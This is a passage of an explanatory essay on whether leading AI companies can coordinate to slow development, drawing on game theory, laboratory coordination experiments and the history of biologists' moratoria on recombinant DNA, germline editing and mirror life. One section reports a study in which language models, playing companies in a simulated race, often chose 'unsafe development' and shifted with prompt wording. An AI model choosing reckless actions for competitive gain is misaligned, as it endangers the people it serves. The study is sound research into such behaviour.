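The firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one ever stops pacing. Below the upper cutoff, this threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. It works whenever the firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. As with the retaliators in Skyrms's repeated game, cooperation depends on what each player would lose later by defecting. But the threat is dangerous if the firms can misread each other, since a misunderstanding would start a permanent race just as cheating would.

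### Hidden models

Companies build and use models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of an advance only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that has secretly started to race can use that lag to build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival responds, and the response can't erase that lead.

With the same numbers and a constant hazard, their formula gives the longest lag at which joint pacing is still an equilibrium:

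| Hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

When the lag is longer than this, both firms still prefer pacing together to racing together, but each would gain by secretly racing, so pacing is no longer an equilibrium. Secrecy has turned the coordination game into something very like a prisoner's dilemma. Companies could restore the coordination game by shortening the lag, even if the danger and their customers' behaviour stayed the same. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside a company, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the lag by tracking internal progress.

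The model may understate the problem because it assumes that a hidden system creates no risk until the company deploys it. If hidden systems can cause a disaster without being deployed, the companies may face that danger before either can see what the other has built.

Openness looks worse in other models. In the two-team race of Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the teams know each other's capabilities before choosing their level of safety. A team that is only slightly ahead then knows that it must skimp on safety to stay ahead. But those teams choose only once, so they can't respond to a rival's restraint. Seeing that a rival has slowed down can encourage a team to do the same, even though knowing how close the rival is can encourage recklessness.

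In their earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh find that openness can help or hurt even when firms do respond. In that model, a firm that stops developing can't start again, so each would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting. At intermediate levels of trust, more transparency can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and restore it only when detection becomes fast enough. Trust here means confidence that the rival is not a firm that will keep developing whatever happens. With too little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. The two papers differ partly because firms in the later one can speed up again, which makes slowing down first less risky. An agreement that lets companies resume quickly may be easier to start than one that demands a permanent halt.

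### What the models leave out

Fudenberg and Koh's model has two firms, but at least half a dozen companies in the United States and China train leading models. In the earlier paper they argue that the logic extends to any number of firms if all of them can see one another stop. Without that visibility, each additional company is another that might be racing in secret. A company that is far behind adds no risk in the model, because only the leader's capability creates risk, but it becomes a problem if it catches up and has no interest in pacing.

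The firms in the model can also both see where the threshold is, and they know exactly how dangerous it is to be a given distance above it. In reality, nobody can measure this. If one company honestly believed that safety research could handle slightly more capability than its rival thought, it would be pacing by its own estimate, but its rival would see it as racing and might retaliate. To pace together, companies would first have to agree on a measure, much as researchers had to agree on benchmarks. A crude measure that they all accept could be more useful for this than a better one that they dispute, provided it isn't badly wrong about the danger.

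In the model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, so each has a strong reason to want the other to be careful. Many real accidents would be smaller. If an accident mainly drove customers away from the company responsible, a rival might gain from it and would have less reason to cooperate in preventing it. The model also leaves out harm to anyone except the firms. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took wider social losses into account.

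Finally, safety in the model advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. Faster safety progress makes pacing much easier to sustain. With a constant hazard, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cutoffs, to 0.25 and 0.5. But some safety research requires access to the most capable models, so slowing their development might slow safety as well. If pacing reduced *g* to 0.25, the cutoffs would rise to 0.75 and 1.5, and a hazard of 0.6 would no longer be enough to sustain pacing. On the other hand, firms in the model pay nothing to develop faster. Real companies spend billions of dollars on training, and spreading that cost over more time gives them another reason to slow down.

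### When rivals disagree about the risk

A more basic objection is that the players may not agree on which game they are in. In every model here except that of Armstrong and colleagues, a high enough cost or risk of disaster makes restraint possible, and the players share the same estimate of it, which real companies and governments do not. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, shows how the game depends on these estimates by letting readers enter their own probability of doom. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the research organization RAND, includes states' beliefs about the costs in its model. Root (2026), also at RAND, finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding accumulating risks, such as misuse, could create conditions for cooperation.

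Suppose that in Fudenberg and Koh's model one firm puts the effective hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.3. The worried firm sees a coordination game and would pace if its rival did. The confident firm sees no reason to pace even if the worried firm does, since by its estimate both would earn more by racing. The worried firm therefore expects a race and joins it, because 0.9 is below the level at which slowing down alone is worthwhile. Reassuring the confident firm that its rival is willing to pace would not help, because it already believes this and would race anyway.

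A firm doesn't have to be confident to cause this problem. If both firms put the hazard at 0.9 but each thinks the other puts it at 0.3, they will race in the same way. They could correct this mistake about each other's beliefs if each published its estimate in a way the other found credible. Askell and colleagues recommend spreading accurate information about what people in the field believe, partly for this reason.

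If the firms really disagree about the danger, reassurance can't resolve the disagreement, so evidence about the danger has to. Evidence that raised the confident firm's estimate from 0.3 to 0.6 would make joint pacing better for it than a joint race. Evidence that lowered the worried firm's estimate to 0.3 would also end the disagreement, and both would then race willingly. People who think the risks of AI are small expect evidence to lower the worried firm's estimate, and if they are right, the companies are not in a trap. A company that fears the race may therefore do more to slow its rivals by publishing what it knows about the danger than by promising to slow down itself.

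## How does a group move from one equilibrium to another?

Even if the leading companies agree about the danger, and each would adopt a costly precaution if the others did, they can remain stuck in the equilibrium where everyone skips it. To get out, either enough of them must change at about the same time, or a few must go first and get the others to follow. Theorists have worked out how many that takes under various assumptions, and experimenters have tried to shift groups of volunteers from one equilibrium to another in the laboratory.

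### Who goes first

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, describes each person by a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In his example, 100 people are in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in. Those two are enough for the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. The two crowds are nearly identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob and the second as law-abiding citizens who watched one person break a window.

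In general, if *F*(*x*) is the share of people with thresholds of *x* or below, and a share *r* has already joined, the share that will have joined by the next step is *F*(*r*). The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people end up rioting when the standard deviation is just under 12.2, but nearly everyone does when it is just over 12.2. We can therefore predict very little about what a group will do from its average willingness.

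An industry has far fewer members than a crowd. If each of five companies is equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to 4, all five adopt a new practice 41 percent of the time, and at most one adopts it 46 percent of the time. In a crowd of 100, with each threshold equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, everyone joins less than 3 percent of the time. It also matters which company's threshold changes. Suppose the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, so only one company adopts. Lowering one of the 2s to 1 would lead all five to adopt, but making the most reluctant company less reluctant, by lowering its threshold from 4 to 3, would still leave only one adopter.

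Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome of such cascades less sensitive to who happens to be in the group, presumably because someone who joins before their threshold is reached can fill a gap in the sequence. But people in Granovetter's model react only to what has already happened, and in the basic version they never leave once they have joined, whereas companies look ahead and can drop a practice as easily as they adopted it.

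### What occasional mistakes do

Another line of theory allows for changes in both directions. Mailath, Kandori and Rob, in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), and Peyton Young, in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), studied populations whose members usually choose the best response to what others have been doing, but occasionally do something else, as an experiment or by mistake. Once in a long while, enough of these deviations coincide to tip the whole population into another equilibrium. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) explains that if errors were very rare, we would almost always see the equilibrium most robust to them. Theorists call this equilibrium stochastically stable. When there are two players, two options and two equilibria of the kind discussed here, it is the risk-dominant one.

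In the earlier example of a costly safety practice, a laboratory had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would adopt the practice before adopting was in its own interest. In a whole industry with the same payoffs, about two-thirds of the companies would have to adopt together before the others wanted to follow. If every company had already adopted the practice, about a third of them dropping it would be enough to make the rest drop it too.

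Suppose ten companies each decide every year whether to adopt a safety practice. A company adopts it if at least two-thirds of the ten did so the year before and skips it otherwise, except that one time in ten it does the opposite. If skipping is the norm, the industry switches to adoption only when at least seven companies adopt by accident in the same year, which happens about once in 110,000 years. The industry switches back when at least four companies skip by accident in the same year, which happens about once in 78 years. If the switches were left to chance, skipping would be the norm more than 99.9 percent of the time.

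These numbers are a poor forecast because no industry lasts 110,000 years. Over a decade or two, where the industry started matters much more than which equilibrium is stochastically stable. The calculation also assumes that accidents are independent, but seven companies could meet and agree to switch together. And it assumes that both kinds of accident are equally common. If skippers tried the practice 30 percent of the time and adopters lapsed only 1 percent of the time, the industry would switch from skipping to adopting about once in 94 years and fall back about once in 500,000 years. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed more generally in 1996 that the theory can favour either equilibrium if error rates depend on what the population is currently doing.

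I think the more useful part of the theory is the asymmetry between the two directions, because payoffs can reverse it.

 

*Learning* (Yildiz, 2024) gives an example in which two people get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. A is both the better outcome and the less risky choice, so accidental switches are more likely to move a group to A than away from it. The same would be true of the safety practice if a laboratory that adopted it alone got 1.5 instead of 0. That laboratory would still do worse than by skipping the practice, which gives 2, but the share of adopters needed to make adoption worthwhile would fall from two-thirds to one-third. A third of the industry could then bring in the rest, and two-thirds would have to drop the practice to undo the change.

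### Why large groups sink

The best-known laboratory evidence comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). The experiment had 107 students in seven groups of 14 to 16. Each round, every student privately chose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. If all chose 7, each earned $1.30. If all chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Any number is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, so this is a stag hunt with many hunters and seven options.

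In the first round, 31 percent of the students chose 7 and only 2 percent chose 1. One cautious person is enough to lower the result for a whole group, and no group's lowest choice was above 4. By the fourth round, the lowest choice was 1 in every group, and by the tenth, 72 percent of the students chose 1. Pairs who kept the same partner did far better, and most of them reached 7.

Much of the difference arises because larger groups need more trust in each member, as with the five laboratories earlier. Someone who is 95 percent sure of each of fifteen others is only 46 percent sure of all fifteen. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, also attributed the pattern to uncertainty about what others would do, and argued that the traditional refinements of equilibrium theory don't explain it.

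Van Huyck and his colleagues also tried to raise effort in the groups where it had fallen. They made effort free for a few rounds, and most students switched to 7. When they restored the cost, the groups soon returned to the lowest level.

### Bonuses, slow growth and talk

A temporary change in payoffs can work better than that. *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2006) tested one. In groups of four, participants acted as employees and chose how many hours to work, from 0 to 40 in steps of ten, for a bonus that depended on the group's lowest choice. The bonus was small at first. Someone who added ten hours gained 10 points if the other three did the same and lost 50 if any of them did not, so adding hours was worthwhile only if she was at least 83 percent sure that all three would too. Most groups ended up at or near zero hours.

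Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus by different amounts. The smallest rise reduced the required confidence to about 63 percent, and the largest to about 36 percent. Effort improved, but to their surprise the large rises worked no better than the small ones. When they later cut the bonus, groups that had reached high effort mostly stayed there.

These groups were much smaller than van Huyck's, which may be the whole reason their gains lasted when those of his students had not. Another possibility is that high effort still carried a risk under the higher bonus, so people who chose it showed that they trusted the others. When effort is free, choosing 7 is weak evidence of what anyone will do once effort costs something again.

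A group can also avoid settling into an inefficient equilibrium in the first place. In Weber, *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), groups that started large never coordinated efficiently. But Weber could build efficient large groups by starting with small ones, which coordinate more easily, and slowly adding people who knew the group's history. Knowing the history matters because a newcomer who has seen everyone choose high effort for several rounds has a reason to expect it again.

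In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017), participants managed the growth of their groups themselves by leaving a group or merging it with another. Larger groups could earn more. Most communities ended up with large, efficient groups, which grew from a few seed groups whose members made the maximum effort and did not panic when somebody's effort briefly dipped. Most participants who had doubts at first eventually joined in.

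Letting people talk has a large effect in some games. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper et al., 1992) reports an experiment in which one option always paid 800 points, and the other paid 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. The second option was therefore worth choosing only if a player was at least 80 percent sure the other would choose it too. In the later rounds, no pair reached the better outcome without communication, compared with 53 percent when one player could send a nonbinding message and 91 percent when both could.

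Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton found in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001) that messages were less effective in games where each player wants the other to take the risky option, whatever she plans to do herself. The two laboratories in the earlier example are in that position, so the 91 percent figure is probably too high for companies exchanging promises about safety.

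### Committed minorities

A few people who refuse to follow the majority can also move a group. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. They repeatedly paired the members of each group and paid them for giving the same name to a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, the team added confederates who always gave the same alternative name. The group adopted the alternative when confederates made up about 25 percent of its members or more, but not when they made up a smaller share.

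In the team's own model, the 25 percent figure depends on how many past encounters people remember, though it is often quoted as a constant. The two names were also equally good, so nobody lost anything by switching once the others had. In the safety example, if a quarter of the industry adopted the practice unconditionally, 56 percent of the remaining companies would still have to switch before adoption became worthwhile. The committed quarter would lose money and customers until then, whereas Centola's confederates had nothing at stake.

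Later experiments make tipping look less dependable. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021), James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler gradually changed participants' preferences until an established norm was bad for the group. In 96 percent of cases, a threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the norm. Many groups kept it, even when members chose the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. Giving participants a common understanding that change would benefit their group helped most groups.

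Sönke Ehret and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment around the 2020 elections in the United States, reported in *Group Identities Can Undermine Social Tipping After Intervention*. After the experimenters changed the incentives, groups whose options had neutral labels moved quickly to a new norm. Groups whose options were labeled with partisan political images got stuck in costly disagreement, although the payoffs were the same. A safety practice that people associate with one political party, or with one company's marketing, might face the same problem.

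### An experiment about an AI race

None of the experiments above concerned AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) asked online volunteers to play companies racing in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them 1.4 points more whatever their rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level.

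Players who chose unsafe development risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings, but only if they won or tied. The probability of the setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that a person's measured attitude to risk would predict how they played. The data supported neither. People did choose unsafe development somewhat more often when the maximum was 10 percent, but the researchers added that condition later. (One caption in the paper gives this difference the wrong way round.)

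The payoffs may explain why raising the risk from 60 to 90 percent made no difference. Consider a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe. If you do the same, you tie and earn 59 points. If you play unsafe once, you win the whole prize, and even at the 90 percent maximum that round carries only a 10 percent risk, so you can expect about 99 points. Playing unsafe every round would give you about 12. The game rewards getting half a step ahead at every level of risk tested.

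The results that gave the paper its title come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest result is that players tended to match each other. Among players who had just chosen safe development, the odds of choosing unsafe development next were nearly twice as high if their rival had just chosen unsafe. In another model that accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent matching may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

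The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After rounds in which both players had played safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048) if the analysis includes each player's first choice, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) if it doesn't. For players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the relationship was reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting these associations as causal, although their paper's title claims that falling behind "drives" unsafe development.

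If people do match their rivals, caution could spread the same way recklessness does, and shifting the race toward safety depends on that. The experiment didn't test this directly. Researchers could test it by having a confederate play safe for several rounds and counting how many rivals follow, or by letting players make promises or inspect each other.

### Language models in the same race

A month later, a team that included both researchers gave the game to language models. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) found that the models differed widely in how often they chose unsafe development. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Human players averaged 56 percent. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close, at 54 percent,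 but individual people covered almost the whole range from always safe to always unsafe, while each model tended to keep to a few patterns of play.

The models also differed in what they responded to. A rival's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on its position in the race, and those of two Gemini models on the level of risk. Telling a model to play a risk-taking executive instead of a very cautious one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's measured attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to how they played.

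Unsafe play did not rise steadily as the number of players increased from three to five. GPT-5-nano's rate was 16 percent with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 83 and 87 percent. These races can't isolate the effect of adding competitors, because the payoffs and prompt length also changed.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. In another test, the team replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The story around the game affected the model's choices when P meant safe, but not when Q did. Models this sensitive to wording are poor stand-ins for company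 executives. The study is more relevant to companies that might let AI agents make competitive decisions, since the choice of model and a sentence in its instructions could matter more than the incentives.

### From volunteers to companies

A handful of AI companies should find it easier to coordinate than a room of students, because they know who the others are, can talk to each other, and decide as teams. *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination* (Francesco Feri, Bernd Irlenbusch and Matthias Sutter, 2010) found that teams coordinated much more efficiently than individuals in a series of such games. *Are Experienced Managers Experts at Overcoming Coordination Failure?* (David Cooper, 2006) found that experienced managers overcame coordination failure faster than undergraduates. Five or six companies would therefore probably coordinate better than the large groups that collapsed to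 the lowest effort.

Other differences make the move harder for companies. Van Huyck's students learned the group's lowest choice after every round, but a company may not know for months what a rival has built. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a long enough delay breaks up joint pacing. A few bad rounds also cost the students only about a dollar each, while a company that adopts a precaution and waits to see whether others follow may lose a large part of its market before it finds out.

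Weber grew his groups slowly, and people waiting to join could not harm those already inside. But if two AI companies agreed on a precaution and planned to admit others later, the companies outside would be competing with them from the first day. Weber's method should therefore work better for precautions that cost little, or that customers will pay for, than for slowing down development.

The experimenters also told their participants what every combination of choices would pay. AI companies have to guess, and they disagree about how likely a disaster is and how much a lead is worth. The experiments are good evidence that smaller groups, a visible history, modest incentives and credible communication help people who already know they are in a coordination game. They don't show whether AI companies are in one, and their numbers, such as 25 percent for a committed minority, should not be applied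 to an industry with different payoffs.

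## What happened when other sciences tried to restrain themselves?

The volunteers in these experiments had a few dollars at stake, but biologists have three times asked one another to give up research that could have made their careers. They paused some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974, have tried since 2015 to prevent the birth of children with edited genes, and have tried since 2024 to stop anyone from building a mirror-image bacterium.

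### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Other biologists warned him that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. His student Janet Mertz told the magazine Distillations that she hadn't wanted to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people".

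By 1974 many more laboratories could do such work. Berg and a few colleagues met at MIT that April, and in July they published an open letter in *Science*. According to Time's *Doomsday*, they asked researchers to stop experiments that used animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

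The pause had much in common with a stag hunt. A biologist who stopped alone could lose a discovery to a rival, but if everyone stopped, nobody would fall behind. The letter appeared where nearly every molecular biologist would see it and know that the others had seen it too. Berg's group also promised a conference to decide what should happen next, so nobody was giving up the work for good. The pause also left room to pursue profits, and Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique during it, in November 1974.

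The conference brought about 150 scientists, along with a few lawyers and other outsiders, to Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975. They replaced the pause with graded containment, under which more dangerous experiments needed stronger barriers against escape. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines based on this idea. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with careful habits, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive if they escaped. At the middle of its three levels, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could keep the inserted DNA going outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as inserting the genes for potent toxins, remained forbidden.

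The strictest part of the pause therefore lasted about seven months, and the guidelines then governed the work for several years. Researchers mostly obeyed them, since the NIH could withdraw their grants, but there were lapses. In 1977 a team in San Francisco admitted that it had cloned the insulin gene using a carrier the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it had destroyed the material and started again.

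The guidelines didn't bind private companies, and after Asilomar, legislators wanted control over the research and activists wanted a ban. According to OODA Loop's *Beneath the biotech boom*, the MIT scholar Robin Scheffler found that standards for industry came later in the 1970s, first in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where local politicians and residents had become involved.

The NIH relaxed the rules because the feared dangers didn't appear. In one test, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The first changes came slowly, partly because the NIH hadn't set out a clear procedure for revising the guidelines, so a proposal to loosen them could look like an attempt to break them. By the early 1980s, the NIH was relaxing them quickly. The episode probably delayed research by two or three years at most.

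MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published a case study of the Asilomar conference by Katja Grace. Its summary, *New report* (2015), calls the dangers that originally worried the scientists "effectively nonexistent" and notes that experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. It also credits the conference with improving laboratory safety and, plausibly, averting regulation. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that researchers can hold back together, but not that they can tell which experiments call for restraint.

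Historians object instead to the meeting's narrow agenda and to who controlled it. Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), pointed out that the organizers excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, and discussed "the means, not the ends". Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the meeting's real legacy is its model of scientists governing themselves. The people who wanted to do the experiments also decided which objections were relevant, and the public, who would have borne the risk, had almost no say.

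The criticism is fair, but the narrow agenda may also have made agreement possible. One of the four participants who weren't scientists brought many of the leaders back 25 years later. He recalls in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that those at the reunion generally agreed the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because its organizers limited the agenda to safety. Biologists could agree more easily on how to contain a tumour virus than on whether anyone should alter human heredity, and they left the question of heredity for later.

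### Editing the human germline

Germline editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, so the resulting child can pass the change on to descendants. It became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In December 2015 the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its organizers declared that it would be "irresponsible" to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. They accepted laboratory research on embryos, but they didn't say who would decide whether a consensus existed. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict conditions.

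In November 2018, as a second summit on gene editing was about to open in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui said he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. He told the summit that he was proud of the work. Over a hundred Chinese scientists quickly condemned him in an open letter, and colleagues abroad condemned him too. One reason was that nobody knew how the editing might affect the girls' health (Hunt, 2026, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*). Several American researchers had known what he intended, and some had advised him against it. None raised a public alarm, and there was no obvious body to tell.

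The norm had not stopped him, but a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. He was convicted of "illegal medical practices", a general charge, because China did not make implanting an edited embryo a specific crime until 2021.

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg and the CRISPR pioneer Emmanuelle Charpentier, called in *Nature* for governments to forbid clinical germline editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Jennifer Doudna, who later shared a Nobel Prize with Charpentier for CRISPR, did not sign and preferred strict regulation. The organizers of the Hong Kong summit had already proposed working out a responsible path toward clinical trials. Almost everyone in this dispute agreed that nobody should make edited babies yet, but they disagreed about whether to call for a ban for a fixed period. This disagreement made it harder for outsiders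 to tell what the field had committed to.

Most scientists kept to the norm anyway. The only gene-edited children publicly known to have been born are the three from He's project. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, Russia's health ministry called it premature, and he did not go ahead.

The pressure now comes mainly from start-ups. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about her new company, the first to announce that it wanted to work toward gene-edited babies. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that the company closed in March 2026 because of what she called "co-founder conflict", and that she started another, Origin Genomics. Origin is in New York testing its gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. A San Francisco company, Preventive, has similar aims. NPR's *This startup wants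 to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) reports that Tie hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift its ban on the Food and Drug Administration considering such experiments.

The technology has also improved. Base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands, has given far more precise results in embryos. One American specialist told Hunt that six years earlier she had thought embryo editing "was a non-starter", but that the new work had revived the possibility. Scientists in the field still warn of large obstacles, and about 70 countries forbid the practice. Three professional societies called for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025 (Foong, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, 2025) and repeated the call that November after news of the companies' plans (ISCT, *Global Scientific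 Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). The bioethicist Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever the rules are loosest.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. In theory, a mirror bacterium could grow much as its natural counterpart does. Immune systems might miss it, because they recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses that keep natural bacteria in check probably couldn't infect it, and most antibiotics probably wouldn't work against it.

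Until recently scientists regarded building a mirror cell as an attractive challenge. Tom Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to design and build mirror cells. Kate Adamala told Carl Zimmer of the *New York Times* (2024) that making one would have created "a second tree of life". She and Glass had started work on a mirror cell in about 2018, as they describe in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*. Meanwhile Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, had begun to worry about the danger and took his concerns to Open Philanthropy, which also funds much of AI safety research.

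In December 2024, 38 experts, including Adamala, Glass and two Nobel laureates, published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They recommended that nobody create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence showed it would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They thought the first mirror organism was at least a decade away.

Part of their case is conjecture. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, but Ireland reports that the evidence on immune systems is less certain. Researchers could test the immune response without making a mirror organism. Ting Zhu, a leading Chinese researcher on mirror molecules, told Chemistry World that he supported a cautious approach but did not expect anyone to synthesize a whole mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future (*Pause work on 'mirror life', recommends panel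 of international experts*).

By February 2026 the signatories believed that nobody was still trying to create mirror organisms. Several American funders had ruled out paying for such work, and a UNESCO bioethics committee had recommended a worldwide moratorium. Britain's main public research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In July the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping research paid for by others would take new legislation. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that no binding international ban exists.

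Scientists disagree more about the steps that lead to a mirror organism. A mirror ribosome, which assembles proteins in a cell, would make useful mirror drugs cheaper but would also be a step toward a mirror bacterium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, told Ireland that he would rather nobody made one but could accept one that was never put into a cell. The Straits Times article proposes stricter scrutiny as research gets closer to a complete organism, similar to Asilomar's graded containment.

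Agreement has probably come quickly because researchers have so little to give up. Chemists can already make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the field as a tiny fraction of synthetic biology. Someone who believes the warning also has no reason to build a mirror bacterium first, even if a rival is trying. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm facing the highest level of danger slows down whatever its competitor does, so it needs no reassurance that the competitor will slow down too. But no one can build a mirror bacterium yet, so the norm has not been tested on anyone able to break it.

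### Five conditions compared

| | Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | Germline editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | Dozens of laboratories | Many laboratories and clinics | None yet |
| Leverage of funders | Strong over universities, weak over companies | Weak over start-ups | Strong over public research, weak over private |
| Visibility of violations | Fairly high, since researchers wanted to publish | Low until a child is born | Low for early steps |
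| Cost of abstaining | A delay of months or a few years | Low for most scientists, high for start-ups | Very low |
| Clarity of the line | Clear lists of experiments | Clear about births, unclear about when to allow them | Clear for whole organisms, disputed for their parts |

The number of actors matters because a larger group is more likely to include one that breaks the norm. A few lapses in recombinant DNA research were tolerable because most of the dangers the rules guarded against proved imaginary. But if even one mirror bacterium escaped, it might be impossible to contain.

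Funders can deter only people who need their money. Berg's colleagues depended on the NIH, but federal agencies can't threaten to withdraw grants from Origin or Preventive, because US law already prevents those agencies from paying for research that destroys human embryos.

Visibility and clarity also depend on each other. He Jiankui's colleagues could see what he was planning, but that would have been more useful if they had agreed in advance on what counted as a breach and whom to tell. With only three cases, one of them barely begun, we can't say how much each condition contributes. How much people give up by abstaining seems especially important, because the strongest pressure on the germline norm has come from companies whose business depends on ending it.

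Leading AI companies meet the first condition, since perhaps half a dozen developers train the most capable models, far fewer than the laboratories that could splice DNA in 1974. They mostly lack the other four. No funder has authority over all of them as the NIH had over biologists, and many of their investors want them to move fast. Rivals may not learn about a hidden model for months, so a breach is harder to detect than in a field where researchers need to publish. A company that holds back may lose customers and revenue, while most mirror biologists had much less to lose. The companies also have no agreed line between models that are safe to build and models that are not, although they could set clear rules about particular acts, such as releasing a model before outsiders have tested it.

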